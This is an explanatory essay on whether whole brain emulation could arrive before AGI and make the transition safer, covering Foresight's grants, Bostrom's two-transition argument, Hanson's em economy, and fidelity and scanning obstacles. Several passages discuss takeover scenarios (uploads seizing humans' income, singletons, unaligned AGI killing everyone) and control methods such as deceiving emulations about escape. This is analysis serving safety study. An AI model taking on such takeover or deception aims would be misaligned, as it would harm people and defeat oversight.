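# Whole brain emulation before AGI: can the order be changed, and would it be safer?

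## The proposal and its origins

Whole brain emulation (WBE) is a proposed technology for running a copy of a particular brain as software. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and for years most people who discussed the idea treated it as a distant prospect. In August 2023 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that has promoted early-stage technologies since 1986, opened a grant programme on the theory that researchers might speed up emulation enough to produce "a re-ordering of technology arrival". It wanted emulation to arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that has the full range of human cognitive abilities but is not copied from a brain. AGI might be unaligned, which means it would pursue goals that conflict with human ones. Foresight suggested that an emulation might be aligned with humans simply because it was copied from one, and that the presence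 of such human-aligned software might reduce the danger from AGI.

### What an emulation is

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) gave the account that most later writers use. A team scans the structure of one brain in detail and uses the scan to build a software model faithful enough to act much as the original would. The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run another's programs by reproducing its low-level functions. An emulation has to match the internal causes as well as the outward results, while a simulation has to match only the results.

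Sandberg and Bostrom formally distinguish simulation from emulation. A system has a state x(t) that changes by a rule f under inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X(t) and rule F, simulates the first if the same inputs, from nearly the same starting state, produce the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. No model of a brain could strictly meet this definition, because brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which even the smallest difference in starting state grows over time. They therefore suggest requiring only that the model's error stay below the level of noise already present in the brain. The emulation would still eventually diverge from the original, but only along paths the original itself might have taken.

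*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain.

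Building an emulation takes three capabilities. The first is recording the brain's activity while the animal is alive, using electrodes or microscopes that detect fluorescent signals from active neurons. The second is mapping the brain's structure, which at present means destroying the brain. Researchers fix the dead brain chemically, slice it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image the sections under an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that join them. The third capability is running the model, preferably inside a simulated or robotic body that supplies it with sensations and carries out its movements. The recordings help modellers set values that the map leaves open, such as how strongly a synapse acts, and test the model's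 predictions.

The 2008 list was slightly different: scanning the brain, translating the scan into a model, and simulating the model. It did not list recording from a living brain separately, because Sandberg and Bostrom wanted to get everything that mattered to function from the scan itself. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still cannot reliably infer function from structure.

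Engineers who want AGI must find a design or training process that yields intelligence, whereas a team that emulates a brain copies something that already works. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that such a team might succeed without understanding how the brain produces intelligence. It would need a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change state. This depends on what they call scale separation, the assumption that there is a level of detail, somewhere between single atoms and the whole brain, below which finer events don't matter to behaviour. They concede that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

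Lo-fi uploading does without a full brain scan and instead trains a model to imitate an individual from video, behaviour or coarse brain data. The example in the 2023 call was to film a laboratory mouse extensively throughout its life, then train a model of the mouse on the footage, with no biological data from its brain. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) records that a working group had sketched such a project that May and put its cost at about $10 million. The group would build a virtual twin of a two-year-old mouse by inferring the structure of an artificial neural network from audio and video recordings. It would then compare the twin with the live animal on new tasks, and scan the connectome as a further check.

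By the definitions above, a model trained only on footage is a simulation, like the diary model, though a life on film contains far more information than a diary. This matters for the safety claim, because if software inherits human values by reproducing the workings of a human brain, there is less reason to think that a model reproducing only behaviour has inherited them. Foresight has funded both routes under one heading, and its later calls also use "lo-fi" for models trained on neural recordings, which fall between the two.

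### Choosing the order of technologies

The idea of choosing which technology comes first is older than the roadmap. Bostrom named it differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, somebody will probably develop it even if it is banned, but people can still influence how fast each technology arrives and possibly in which order. He recommended "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Under this approach, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons, and defences against destructive nanotechnology should come before offensive nanotechnology.

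Bostrom had presented an earlier version to a Foresight gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001, and the published paper already contains the beginnings of the emulation plan. He wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because it could help to manage nanotechnology's risks. His main exception concerned uploading, which nanotechnology would make much easier. The preferred order might reverse if it mattered that people reach superintelligence "via uploading rather than through artificial intelligence", but he left open whether it did.

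Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that the category is defined well enough to guide funding. Some thoughtful people have told Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces are obviously protective, and others that they are obviously dangerous. Bostrom's own paper listed superintelligence among the technologies to promote, which Nielsen suspects few people would accept today. Emulation is also hard to classify, because neuroscience that helps to copy a brain may also help to design an AI. Funding emulation also applies only half of Bostrom's definition, since it speeds up a technology that its backers consider protective but does nothing to slow AGI. It can therefore change which arrives first only if it speeds up emulation enough.

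### From the roadmap to the workshops

The 2008 roadmap grew out of a workshop that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held on 26 and 27 May 2007, with invited experts in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. Sandberg and Bostrom's reasons for studying emulation included its use as a test bed for neuroscience, the economic effects of copyable brains, back-up copies of individuals, and questions in the philosophy of mind. AI safety was not one of their reasons. They listed AI as a field that would gain from partial results, through neuromorphic engineering, which borrows principles from the brain without copying any individual. Later writers treated this spin-off as a hazard. Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned AI once more, when discussing forecasting, as a technology that might overtake emulation.

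The roadmap also ranks criteria for success, which are useful for judging later claims. The lowest levels are a parts list and a complete scan. The next are a model with the generic activity of a brain, one with the full behaviour and learning capacity of the species, and one that keeps most of the memories and skills of a particular individual. At the highest level, Sandberg and Bostrom placed emulations that could fill a human social role, such as a job, that are conscious, or that count as the same person as the original. They concentrated on the levels up to the individual brain and set the rest aside. The safety plan requires emulations that can at least hold a job, because an emulation that cannot do useful work offers no counterweight to AGI. The plan does not obviously require settling whether an emulation is the same person as the original.

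People who worried about AI soon took an interest. Anna Salamon reports in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that in an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the vast majority of workshop participants thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI. A poll at one event is thin evidence, but it shows that the intuition was already common in those circles. Salamon and Carl Shulman worked at the time for the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). AGI-11's *Schedule* (2011) lists her talk on their joint work for 4 August 2011, in a workshop on the future of AGI. MIRI (2014) released the video and transcript in January 2014.

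In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon judged that an emulation-first path would probably be safer. Salamon was least certain whether anyone could make emulation come first, and warned that the hardware, imaging and neuroscience behind it would also speed up brain-like AI. Salamon called the idea "at least worth investigating" but did not recommend a crash programme.

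The investigation was slow to come. Carboncopies, a foundation devoted to emulation, held a workshop on the subject in 2019. In its *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, founder Randal Koene interviewed Sandberg, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. According to the Foresight Institute, the plan was revived in 2023 because many people had come to expect AGI sooner. Earlier discussions had assumed that emulation was a long way off and that AGI might come at almost any time, and they had reached no consensus on whether the neuroscience would boost AGI without helping safety. If AGI is nearer, a protective technology is more valuable, but there is also less time to build it.

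Sandberg and Foresight's president, Allison Duettmann, chaired a meeting of about thirty researchers in Oxfordshire on 22 and 23 May 2023. The researchers heard short talks, formed working groups and voted on projects. The prizes were small: $3,000 for a survey of methods for imaging neurons and synapses, $2,000 for a plan to upload the simplest possible set of neurons and verify that the copy had captured a memory, and $1,000 for a map of brain-computer interfaces that might help AI safety. The Foresight Institute later reported that the researchers had also discussed drawbacks, including the possibility that progress on emulation might uncover the core of human cognition and so speed up AI.

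The second workshop, held in Berkeley on 21 and 22 May 2024, drew about sixty people and had a wider agenda than the first. In *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, Rao (2024) sorts the proposals into high-fidelity emulation, lo-fi emulation, brain-computer interfaces and "prosocial" AI, meaning artificial systems with built-in traits such as empathy. At the workshop, Foresight proposed a $20 million programme of fast grants and a grand prize for emulation, and announced a $1 million prize for a lo-fi mouse brain. The organisers of the first workshop had hoped to publish a successor to the 2008 roadmap by then, but participants were still working on it.

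### The grants

In its August 2023 call, Foresight offered $1–1.2 million a year across three areas: neurotechnology, including emulation and lo-fi uploading; cryptography and security; and safe interaction among many AI systems. Unusually for a call of this kind, it invited both emulation projects and work on why the area might be an unsuitable focus.

By January 2025 the budget had grown to $4.5–5.5 million a year across four areas, according to Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant RFP* (2025). One area was now called "Neurotech to Integrate with or Compete Against AGI". It covered brain-computer interfaces as well as emulation, so the total is only an upper limit on what emulation received. Later that year the Foresight Institute called the area "Neurotech for AI Safety". In the third-quarter round, Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* carried a notice that the programme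 was changing focus and would fund only a few exceptional projects. It also stated a preference for pragmatic approaches such as lo-fi emulation over "costly long-term research", a description that fits high-fidelity emulation fairly well.

The money has gone to components and pilot studies. Roman Bauer of the University of Surrey simulates how a brain develops from a single precursor cell, aiming to grow a model brain in software. Logan Collins of Washington University proposed combining X-ray imaging with a technique that expands tissue, to map human brains much faster. Catalin Mitelut, of New York University and the University of Basel, models rodent behaviour to develop a kind of Turing test for copies of animals. The Foresight Institute also lists seed funding for a project to measure how every neuron in the roundworm *C. elegans* turns inputs into outputs, and a grant for a report on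 emulation at human scale.

Emulation remains on Foresight's list in 2026, though in a different place. Foresight reorganised its grants around research hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. The listing service fundsforNGOs put the whole programme's budget at about $3 million a year in its entry for a round that closed in May. Participants in the 2024 workshop had guessed that a human emulation would cost billions. The next call closed on 31 October, with typical grants of $30,000 to $100,000. Review takes about three months, so decisions should come near the end of January 2027.

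Foresight Institute's *AI-first science* still presents emulation as "a promising alternative to misaligned AI". But the category now groups emulation with nanotechnology and longevity research, and Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* introduces that group as "the work a good AI transition makes possible". That description puts emulation after capable AI, the reverse of the order proposed in 2023. The selection criteria fit the 2023 order better, because applicants must still show that they can reduce existential risk from AI, with concrete milestones within one to three years.

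### What the strategy needs

The organisers of the 2023 workshop listed three conditions that the strategy depends on. AGI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to accelerate emulation significantly, and the acceleration must not introduce other risks or ethical problems. The first two together require that emulation can arrive before AGI. The list omits a question Salamon had raised in 2011, whether getting emulations first would make the world safer. The organisers largely assumed that it would, because they described emulations as human-aligned.

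The strategy therefore depends on three premises: that a world that gets emulations first is safer than one that gets AGI first, that emulation can come first, and that the harm from speeding up dangerous AI would not outweigh the attempt's benefits. The third premise would need its own defence even if the other two looked likely, because the attempt might fail partway, giving AI developers new neuroscience without producing an emulation.

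## Whether a world with emulations first would be safer

Salamon and Shulman expected emulations to lead to AGI anyway. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster, so a world with emulations but no AGI would not last long. Their case for putting emulations first is that emulated people would be better placed than biological people to build AGI safely.

Salamon thought the present world was unstable too. She expected it to end in one of four lasting states: human extinction, totalitarianism, a controlled intelligence explosion, or an uncontrolled one. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in ability as machines design better machines. She asked whether developing emulations first would improve the odds of a good outcome.

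She gave several reasons to think it would. Emulations would have human values and be relatively well understood, whereas the designers of an AGI would have to find one of a small set of safe goals among a very large number of possible ones. Because people already know roughly how humans behave, they could prepare safeguards before the first emulation runs. Emulated people might also take a longer view, since they could live indefinitely. And they would speed up along with the computers they run on, so the hardware available for dangerous AI experiments would seem to them to improve more slowly.

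Salamon's main example is an arms race. The United States was four years ahead of the next country to build a nuclear bomb. If a project with a similar lead developed emulation first and had enough hardware to run its emulations at a thousand times human speed, its four calendar years would become 4,000 subjective years, which it could spend on careful safety measures before a rival caught up. The example depends on the leader keeping its lead, choosing to spend it on safety, and being able to reach that speed.

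### Speed and cost

The last assumption looks doubtful on present hardware. A rough estimate from April 2026 puts the maximum speed of an emulation at about five times real time. At that speed, a four-year lead would give emulations about 20 subjective years.

The need to keep the whole model in step limits how fast an emulation can run. It has to update its neurons about every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and every chip must finish one step before any chip begins the next. At N times real time, each step can therefore take no more than about 100/N microseconds. If 20,000 chips share the brain's 86 billion neurons, each chip handles about 4.3 million and takes roughly 11 microseconds to update them. Running at five times real time allows 20 microseconds per step, which leaves some time for the chips to exchange signals. Running at ten times allows only 10, which is too short even for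 the calculation. Adding chips would shorten the calculation, but a message between machines would still take about a microsecond to go out and back, and a thousandfold speed-up would allow only 0.1 microseconds for the whole step.

Even a fivefold speedup is optimistic compared with what researchers have achieved. In 2024 a team ran a model of 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips at about 1/120 of real-time speed.

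The same estimate is that one emulation would need about 20,000 Nvidia data-centre chips of the H100 class, a number determined by memory. The state of all the synapses takes up some 3 to 5 petabytes, and each H100 holds 80 gigabytes. 20,000 chips would hold only 1.6 petabytes, so the estimate assumes that engineers can compress the state by about half or more. Without compression, one emulation would need at least 37,500 chips.

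At $2 per chip-hour, running an emulation on 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour. In that hour it would do between one and five hours of thinking, depending on its speed. A skilled professional costs about $200 an hour, so emulated work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as human work. Running one emulation throughout Salamon's four-year lead would cost about $1.4 billion. If one forecast is right that the world will have 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, one per cent of them could run 50 emulations.

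Fifty emulations running for four years at fivefold speed would do 1,000 person-years of work, but the same money would buy about 40,000 person-years from biological researchers. Paying more for emulations makes sense only if the work has to be done in sequence, so that extra people don't help, or requires copies of one particular trusted person.

These figures could fall a long way. Purpose-built hardware might raise the speed limit, and some estimates of the computing needed to match the brain's useful work are about a thousand times lower than those for a detailed biological model. But a project that simplifies the model to save money may lose some of the detail that makes the emulation trustworthy. Salamon's example was conditional on plentiful fast hardware, so the newer numbers don't refute her reasoning, but they imply that an emulation running on chips like today's would lose most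 of the time advantage.

### Two transitions

Bostrom was unsure that developing emulations before AI would be safer, even if the emulations ran extremely fast. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he considered three supposed advantages of emulation over AI and had doubts about each, according to *Superintelligence 27*, Katja Grace's guide for an online reading group.

People would understand an emulation's performance better than an AI's, because they have long experience of what human minds can and cannot do. But that experience is little help in predicting how a mind would respond to attempts to enhance it, and careful engineers might design an AI to be understandable from the start.

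An emulation would also inherit human motives, although Bostrom thought that preserving them might require a more faithful copy than economically useful work would. Humans can be selfish and cruel, and it is hard to predict what even a good person would do after being copied, made far more intelligent and given a chance to rule the world.

The third supposed advantage is a slower takeoff, meaning a slower rise from human-level machine intelligence to something far beyond it. Emulations use computing power inefficiently, so there may be less spare hardware for them to exploit when they arrive. They might also surpass humanity in speed and numbers without becoming much cleverer. A slower takeoff would give people more time to correct mistakes. It would also make a multipolar outcome more likely, in which several powers compete and none can impose order. Bostrom doubted that this was desirable.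 Grace's guide also questions whether takeoff would be slower, since there is some reason to expect abrupt progress on emulation.

Bostrom's larger worry was the second transition, the later arrival of AGI in a world that already has emulations. Mature AI would make emulations obsolete for nearly every purpose, and the reverse is not true. Building AGI first therefore means going through one dangerous transition, while building emulations first means going through two. Let a be the risk of catastrophe if AGI comes first, r₁ the risk from the arrival of emulations, and r₂ the risk from AGI once emulations exist. Emulation first is safer only if

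r₁ + (1 − r₁)r₂ < a.

Bostrom put no numbers on these risks, but an invented example shows how demanding the condition is. If AGI carries a 20 per cent risk when it comes first, and having emulations beforehand halves that to 10 per cent, the emulation transition itself must carry a risk below about 11 per cent for the total risk to be lower.

Bostrom did think that r₂ would be lower than a. Fast and numerous emulations would be closer to an AI in ability than biological humans are, so they should find the AI easier to control. The leading project could also use its head start as Salamon described. In Bostrom's example, which was more extreme than hers, a six-month lead at 100,000 times human speed gives 50,000 subjective years. The same lead at five times human speed gives two and a half subjective years.

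He concluded that emulations would probably make the arrival of AGI safer, but that the total risk was very unclear once he added the risk from the emulations themselves. Promoting emulation looked most attractive to someone who:

- is very pessimistic that humans can solve the problem of controlling AI
- is not too worried about a second transition, a multipolar outcome, or AI built from borrowed pieces of neuroscience
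- expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time by default
- wants superintelligence neither very early nor very late.

All four must hold. People are most often interested in emulation because they are pessimistic about controlling AI, but on Bostrom's account that pessimism is not enough by itself.

### The em economy

The size of r₁ depends on what a society of emulations would be like. The economist Robin Hanson gives the most detailed description in *The Age of Em* (2016), where he calls an emulated person an em. He assumes that ems are cheap to make and applies standard economics and other sciences to work out the consequences.

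An employer can train one em for a job and copy it a million times, so the supply of labour grows as fast as factories can produce hardware. Competition then pushes wages down. Hanson estimates that once companies have scanned about 1,000 competing humans and found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages will fall to within a factor of four of the cost of running an em. In his scenario, most ems descend from the most productive few hundred or thousand people. They work most of the time, and many are temporary copies that end after a short task. A typical em runs at a thousand times human speed, and the economy doubles every few weeks.

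Biological humans can no longer earn wages in this world, and those who own investments live on the returns. Their wealth grows quickly but shrinks as a share of the total. Hanson compares them to today's retired people, who are rarely killed or robbed. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* argues instead that much cleverer uploads would find a way to take the humans' income, and that humans would then die out unless the uploads chose to support them. Hanson's comparison seems weak, because today's workers share laws and families with retired people and expect to retire themselves, whereas an em will never become a biological human.

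Hanson offers the scenario as a conditional forecast. When Horgan asked him in *When Simulations Replace Reality* whether it was a prediction or a thought experiment, he replied that it might not happen, but that any scenario with at least a one per cent chance deserves a book. He doesn't present the em world as a plan for making AI safe, but he judges it fairly favourably because he thinks most ems would find their lives worth living. He also recommends accelerating one part of the work, the modelling of brain cells.

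Ems require cheap computers, good scans and accurate cell models, and any of the three could arrive last. If computers come last, people can see ems coming and the change is broad. If cell models come last, the computers and scans will already be available, so ems would appear with little warning and only a few people would control them. Speeding up cell models makes this abrupt transition less likely. The slower takeoff on Bostrom's list therefore seems to depend on the order in which the components arrive.

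In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson said that the em era might last only a year or two before something else replaced it. An em running a thousand times faster than a human would experience that as one or two thousand years, but a biological human would face the second transition almost immediately after the first. Hanson thinks human-level AI would be unlikely to grow explosively from one small place and take over the world, partly because the em economy would have doubled many times by then.

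Salamon imagines one leading project that uses its lead to work on safety, whereas Hanson's ems do whatever work pays, and those who develop AI run just as fast as those who try to make it safe. Both the benefit and the danger would also depend on low running costs. At $8,000 to $40,000 per hour of thought, there would be no em economy and little displacement of human workers, but hardly any emulated safety research either. If costs fell far enough to run millions of safety researchers, they would also have fallen far enough for everything Hanson describes.

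### Copies that act as one

Competition might also change what emulations want. Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related copies whose members are willing to be deleted to advance the group's aims.

Such a group has a large productivity advantage. It can save an emulation at its most alert and motivated moment, run a fresh copy of that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. It can test thousands of teaching methods or brain adjustments on identical copies, keep the best result and erase the rest. An emulation that cares about its own survival would resist this treatment. Where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage lets superorganisms outbid everyone else for the computers that emulations need to survive.

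Governments could ban the practice, but a country that allowed it might grow so quickly that others had to allow it too or submit. Shulman also imagines a war in which the attacker would destroy its enemy but lose 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. That loss would be a catastrophe for ordinary individuals, but no worse than routine deletion for a superorganism that can replace its dead as soon as it has new hardware.

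The same technique could make emulations more trustworthy. A group can test one saved state exhaustively, copy it, and restore every copy to that state before experience changes its values. Salamon had pointed to the same possibility and joked that Big Brother could use it too. A government could staff its police and army with billions of identical loyal copies, and Shulman notes that they could enforce a liberal constitution as easily as a permanent dictatorship. Rival states could also check compliance with a treaty by sending joint inspection teams of copies from each side. Regularly restoring the copies to their saved states would keep them from carrying secrets home.

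Shulman expects superorganisms to make it easier to form a singleton, a single authority that can decide the world's most important questions. That would raise the danger of a bad singleton but lower the danger that unrestrained competition will eliminate human values from the population. He recommends choosing and testing the first emulations very carefully, because their characters might last.

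He calls the argument a very brief sketch, and it relies on some people being willing to be deleted. As evidence that some would be, he cites a 2009 survey of philosophers in which more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Agreeing to end while other copies carry on goes well beyond holding that view, though selection would need only a few willing people to start with. Resetting is also a problem for Salamon's plan, because a copy that returns to its saved state forgets what it has learned. A safety project lasting centuries would have to either let its researchers change or keep passing its results to newcomers.

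### Fidelity and trust

All of this assumes that the first copies have their originals' values. Small chemical changes can alter a person's mind without making it incoherent. Common antidepressants change how people process emotion, and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form memories. Some studies link a change of one amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, to differences in thinking style. By contrast, people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still speak and reason.

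Building an emulation requires knowing how neurons respond to signals over milliseconds, which neuroscientists understand fairly well, and also the update rules by which neurons and synapses change over minutes to days. Learning and memory depend on these update rules, which depend on the chemistry that drugs and genes disturb. If a team gets the rules slightly wrong, the emulation may talk like the original person but learn differently and slowly become someone else, and a short test might not catch the error.

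An emulation without the update rules might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories or develop an idea, so it could not do years of safety research.

A team could instead use machine learning to fill the gaps, training the unknown parts until the whole model performs well. This weakens the claim that the emulation inherits human values. Many different learning algorithms might produce competent behaviour, and the training would reward competence whether or not the model worked like a human brain. The model could seem human for half a minute and then drift away from human behaviour as its artificial learning rules changed it.

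This objection applies most strongly to lo-fi uploading, where a trained model supplies nearly all of the internal workings. Training a model on footage of someone's life selects for matching that person in the filmed situations. The footage won't include the person thinking at several times human speed or deciding whether to give up power over a rival, and those are the situations in which safety depends on their values. Lo-fi models might avoid much of the cost of a detailed emulation, and they could still be useful as imitations.

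The first working emulation may not be a copy of any one person either. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from thousands of people's scans. She begins as an incoherent average, and the company adjusts her by trial and error until she can think. To align her, it then places her in staged situations, deceives her about whether she has escaped, and responds to bad choices by erasing her memory and changing her parameters. Bradley and Saad don't predict that a typical emulation will be treated this way. But if the first emulations did resemble Emma, their developers would face the alignment problem that emulation was supposed to avoid.

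Emma's case also illustrates a moral objection to the safeguards. Salamon and Shulman relied on testing, resetting and editing to make emulations trustworthy, but Bradley and Saad argue that such treatment would seriously wrong a being with human-like experiences. Salamon acknowledged that moral objections might prevent these practices. Bostrom also warned that if ethical rules slow down research on emulations' motives, developers may enhance emulations before anyone has checked their goals, or less scrupulous teams may take the lead. He suggested a gentler safeguard, in which a project enhances a few copies at a time and unenhanced copies examine them before the project enhances the rest. The examiners would have to be trustworthy and able to detect corruption in minds cleverer than their own.

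Some sceptics doubt that even a perfect emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI. Developers can inspect and retrain an AI, and they will have put far more effort into testing it than anyone has put into testing a human for such a role. This argument holds only if AI alignment methods work reasonably well. If they fail, an AI may have no concern for people, while a faithful emulation would at least start with ordinary human motives.

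One critic who argued in 2026 that emulation research is likely to do net harm still thinks a true emulation would be worth its risks. An emulated person could damage their own values while modifying their mind, or be corrupted by power and by separation from the rest of humanity. The critic accepts those risks because unaligned AGI seems likely to kill everyone, and a mostly aligned emulation might find a way to prevent that. The critic counts an emulation as true only if it behaves as a human would over long periods, including how it learns. A frozen model, a model patched with machine learning, and a lo-fi copy all fall well short of this standard, so the argument is not a reason to prefer any of them to AGI.

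## Whether emulation can arrive before AGI

Nobody has yet emulated even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, although researchers published its wiring in 1986. The most advanced model reproduces the worm's basic movements, but the model's synapses never change, so it cannot learn. It also doesn't copy any individual worm.

The main shortage is data. Modellers can write equations for a neuron, but they lack most of the measurements from living brains needed to fit those equations. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method can yet record every spike from at least 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), reports that the best recordings cover about half the neurons of a worm held still, and less than a third when it crawls.

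In mice, optical methods can record from about a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second. Schons estimates that a full recording needs 200 readings a second from every neuron, or 14 billion a second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. The human figure is about 860,000 times the present rate. Schons expects whole-brain recording in mammals to remain infeasible for now, so modellers will have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecules. He calls that approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

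More computing power would run a simulation faster, but it would not supply the missing data on how the brain is wired. The 2024 simulation of 86 billion neurons had no wiring diagram of a human brain to work from. It used connections estimated from an MRI scan a million times coarser than a cell, and each neuron had only a tenth to a fifth of the real number of synapses.

The field is also tiny. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even counting overlapping specialities.

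### The fly results of 2026

Researchers have got furthest with the fruit fly. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom its antennae and then eats. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more modest system, which joins existing models of a fly's brain and body. The brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons, connected according to a real fly's connectome. Every 15 milliseconds, the software activates the sensory neurons that match events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, and lets the activity spread through the network. It then reads the activity of a handful of the more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body.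 Hand-chosen rules convert this activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, carry out the movements.

The controllers therefore produce most of what a viewer sees. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) argues that a short script could replace the brain model and the video would look much the same. The script would make the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk.

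An experiment at the University of Washington supports this criticism. In *The digital sphinx*, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body. They trained the software linking the two with reinforcement learning, which works by trial and reward. The fly walked with a simulated worm brain, so realistic walking is poor evidence that a brain model is accurate. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report on emulation, concedes in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that his fly is "not a full blown copy".

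Some of Eon's advisers were unhappy with the announcement. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Hanson, who also advises Eon, reposted Hayworth's comment, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Carboncopies responded by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success.

Eon acknowledges that its fly model also largely lacks learning, hormonal changes and internal states. For example, a real fly reacts differently to sugar when it is hungry than when it is well fed, but the model does not represent hunger.

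In September 2026 an international consortium published the largest complete brain map so far, a connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord with 166,700 neurons and 125 million connections. According to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. That is about half an hour per neuron, even though software did the initial tracing.

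The nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, contains the circuits that turn the brain's commands into leg movements. Modellers could now try to replace controllers like Eon's with the fly's own wiring, which would be a much better test of whether a connectome can produce behaviour. But the human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as the fly. Januszewski and Jain, who worked on the fly map at Google, write in *A connectomics milestone* (2026) that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach".

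### What a human emulation still needs

A team would first have to image a whole brain finely enough to resolve features about 15 nanometres across. Electron microscopes have that resolution, but a human brain might yield 30 to 40 million slices. At current speeds, 20 microscopes would take about four years to image a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so imaging it would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years and cost roughly $100 billion.

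Expansion microscopy could be much cheaper than electron microscopy. Technicians infuse the tissue with a gel that swells it to between 16 and 24 times its original width, so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve the synapses. They can also attach fluorescent labels to particular proteins. Electron microscopes reveal little about these proteins, which help determine how each synapse behaves.

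The best demonstrated version of the technique would need about 900,000 microscope-years to image a human brain. Other light microscopes collect data 56 times faster, but not yet at a fine enough resolution. An instrument that combined that speed with the necessary resolution would reduce the requirement to about 16,000 microscope-years, at a cost of around $4 billion, but nobody has demonstrated one yet. Extra rounds of protein labelling would multiply the time and cost.

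The next obstacle is correcting the software's tracing. Experts proofreading one cubic millimetre of human cortex spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, a tracing system from Google Research, reduces human proofreading about eightyfold. That would still leave nearly four billion hours, or about two million years of full-time work, so software would have to do almost all of the checking.

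Many experts expect that to happen soon. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make mapping easier by giving each neuron its own combination of protein labels, so that software can distinguish neighbouring cells by colour. The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on small animals. It would have to fall to one cent per neuron for a human connectome to cost $1 billion.

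Even a perfect map would show the brain at only one moment. To run an emulation for long, a team also needs the rules for how synapses change, which they do at several speeds. A synapse may change for a few seconds after a burst of activity, or undergo more lasting changes over minutes and hours. Synapses also form and disappear over days and weeks. Biologists understand the slower changes least, and nobody can observe them across a whole brain because both kinds of microscopy destroy the tissue and capture each synapse only once.

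A team could instead grow neurons in the laboratory, stimulate them in controlled ways, and destroy batches at set times to measure how their molecules had changed. The resulting dataset would record how each type of neuron, starting in a given state, responds to given inputs. A million such measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many would be enough. Because most differences between people probably lie in their wiring, much of this money might need to be spent only once.

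Researchers have made some progress on learning in real circuits. Januszewski and Jain describe a study that combined a connectome of part of an elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other data to explain how that circuit learns. The study covers one specialised circuit, but it suggests that connectomes can help researchers find update rules.

Without those rules, a model can hold a new thought only as continuing electrical activity, and nothing remains of the thought when that activity fades. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), an online dialogue about fast routes to emulation, compares such a model to H.M., a patient who could not form new memories after brain surgery. The model would be more impaired than H.M., who could still learn physical skills.

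Readers of the dialogue disagreed about how much this would matter. One guessed that a fixed copy of a mathematics olympiad gold medallist, uploaded just before the exam, would still do well. Another replied that the medallist had done most of the hard learning in the preceding months, and that a copy unable to master new subjects would add little to existing AI. The reply seems stronger for AI safety research, because the problems are new and results have to build on one another.

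### Comparing the dates

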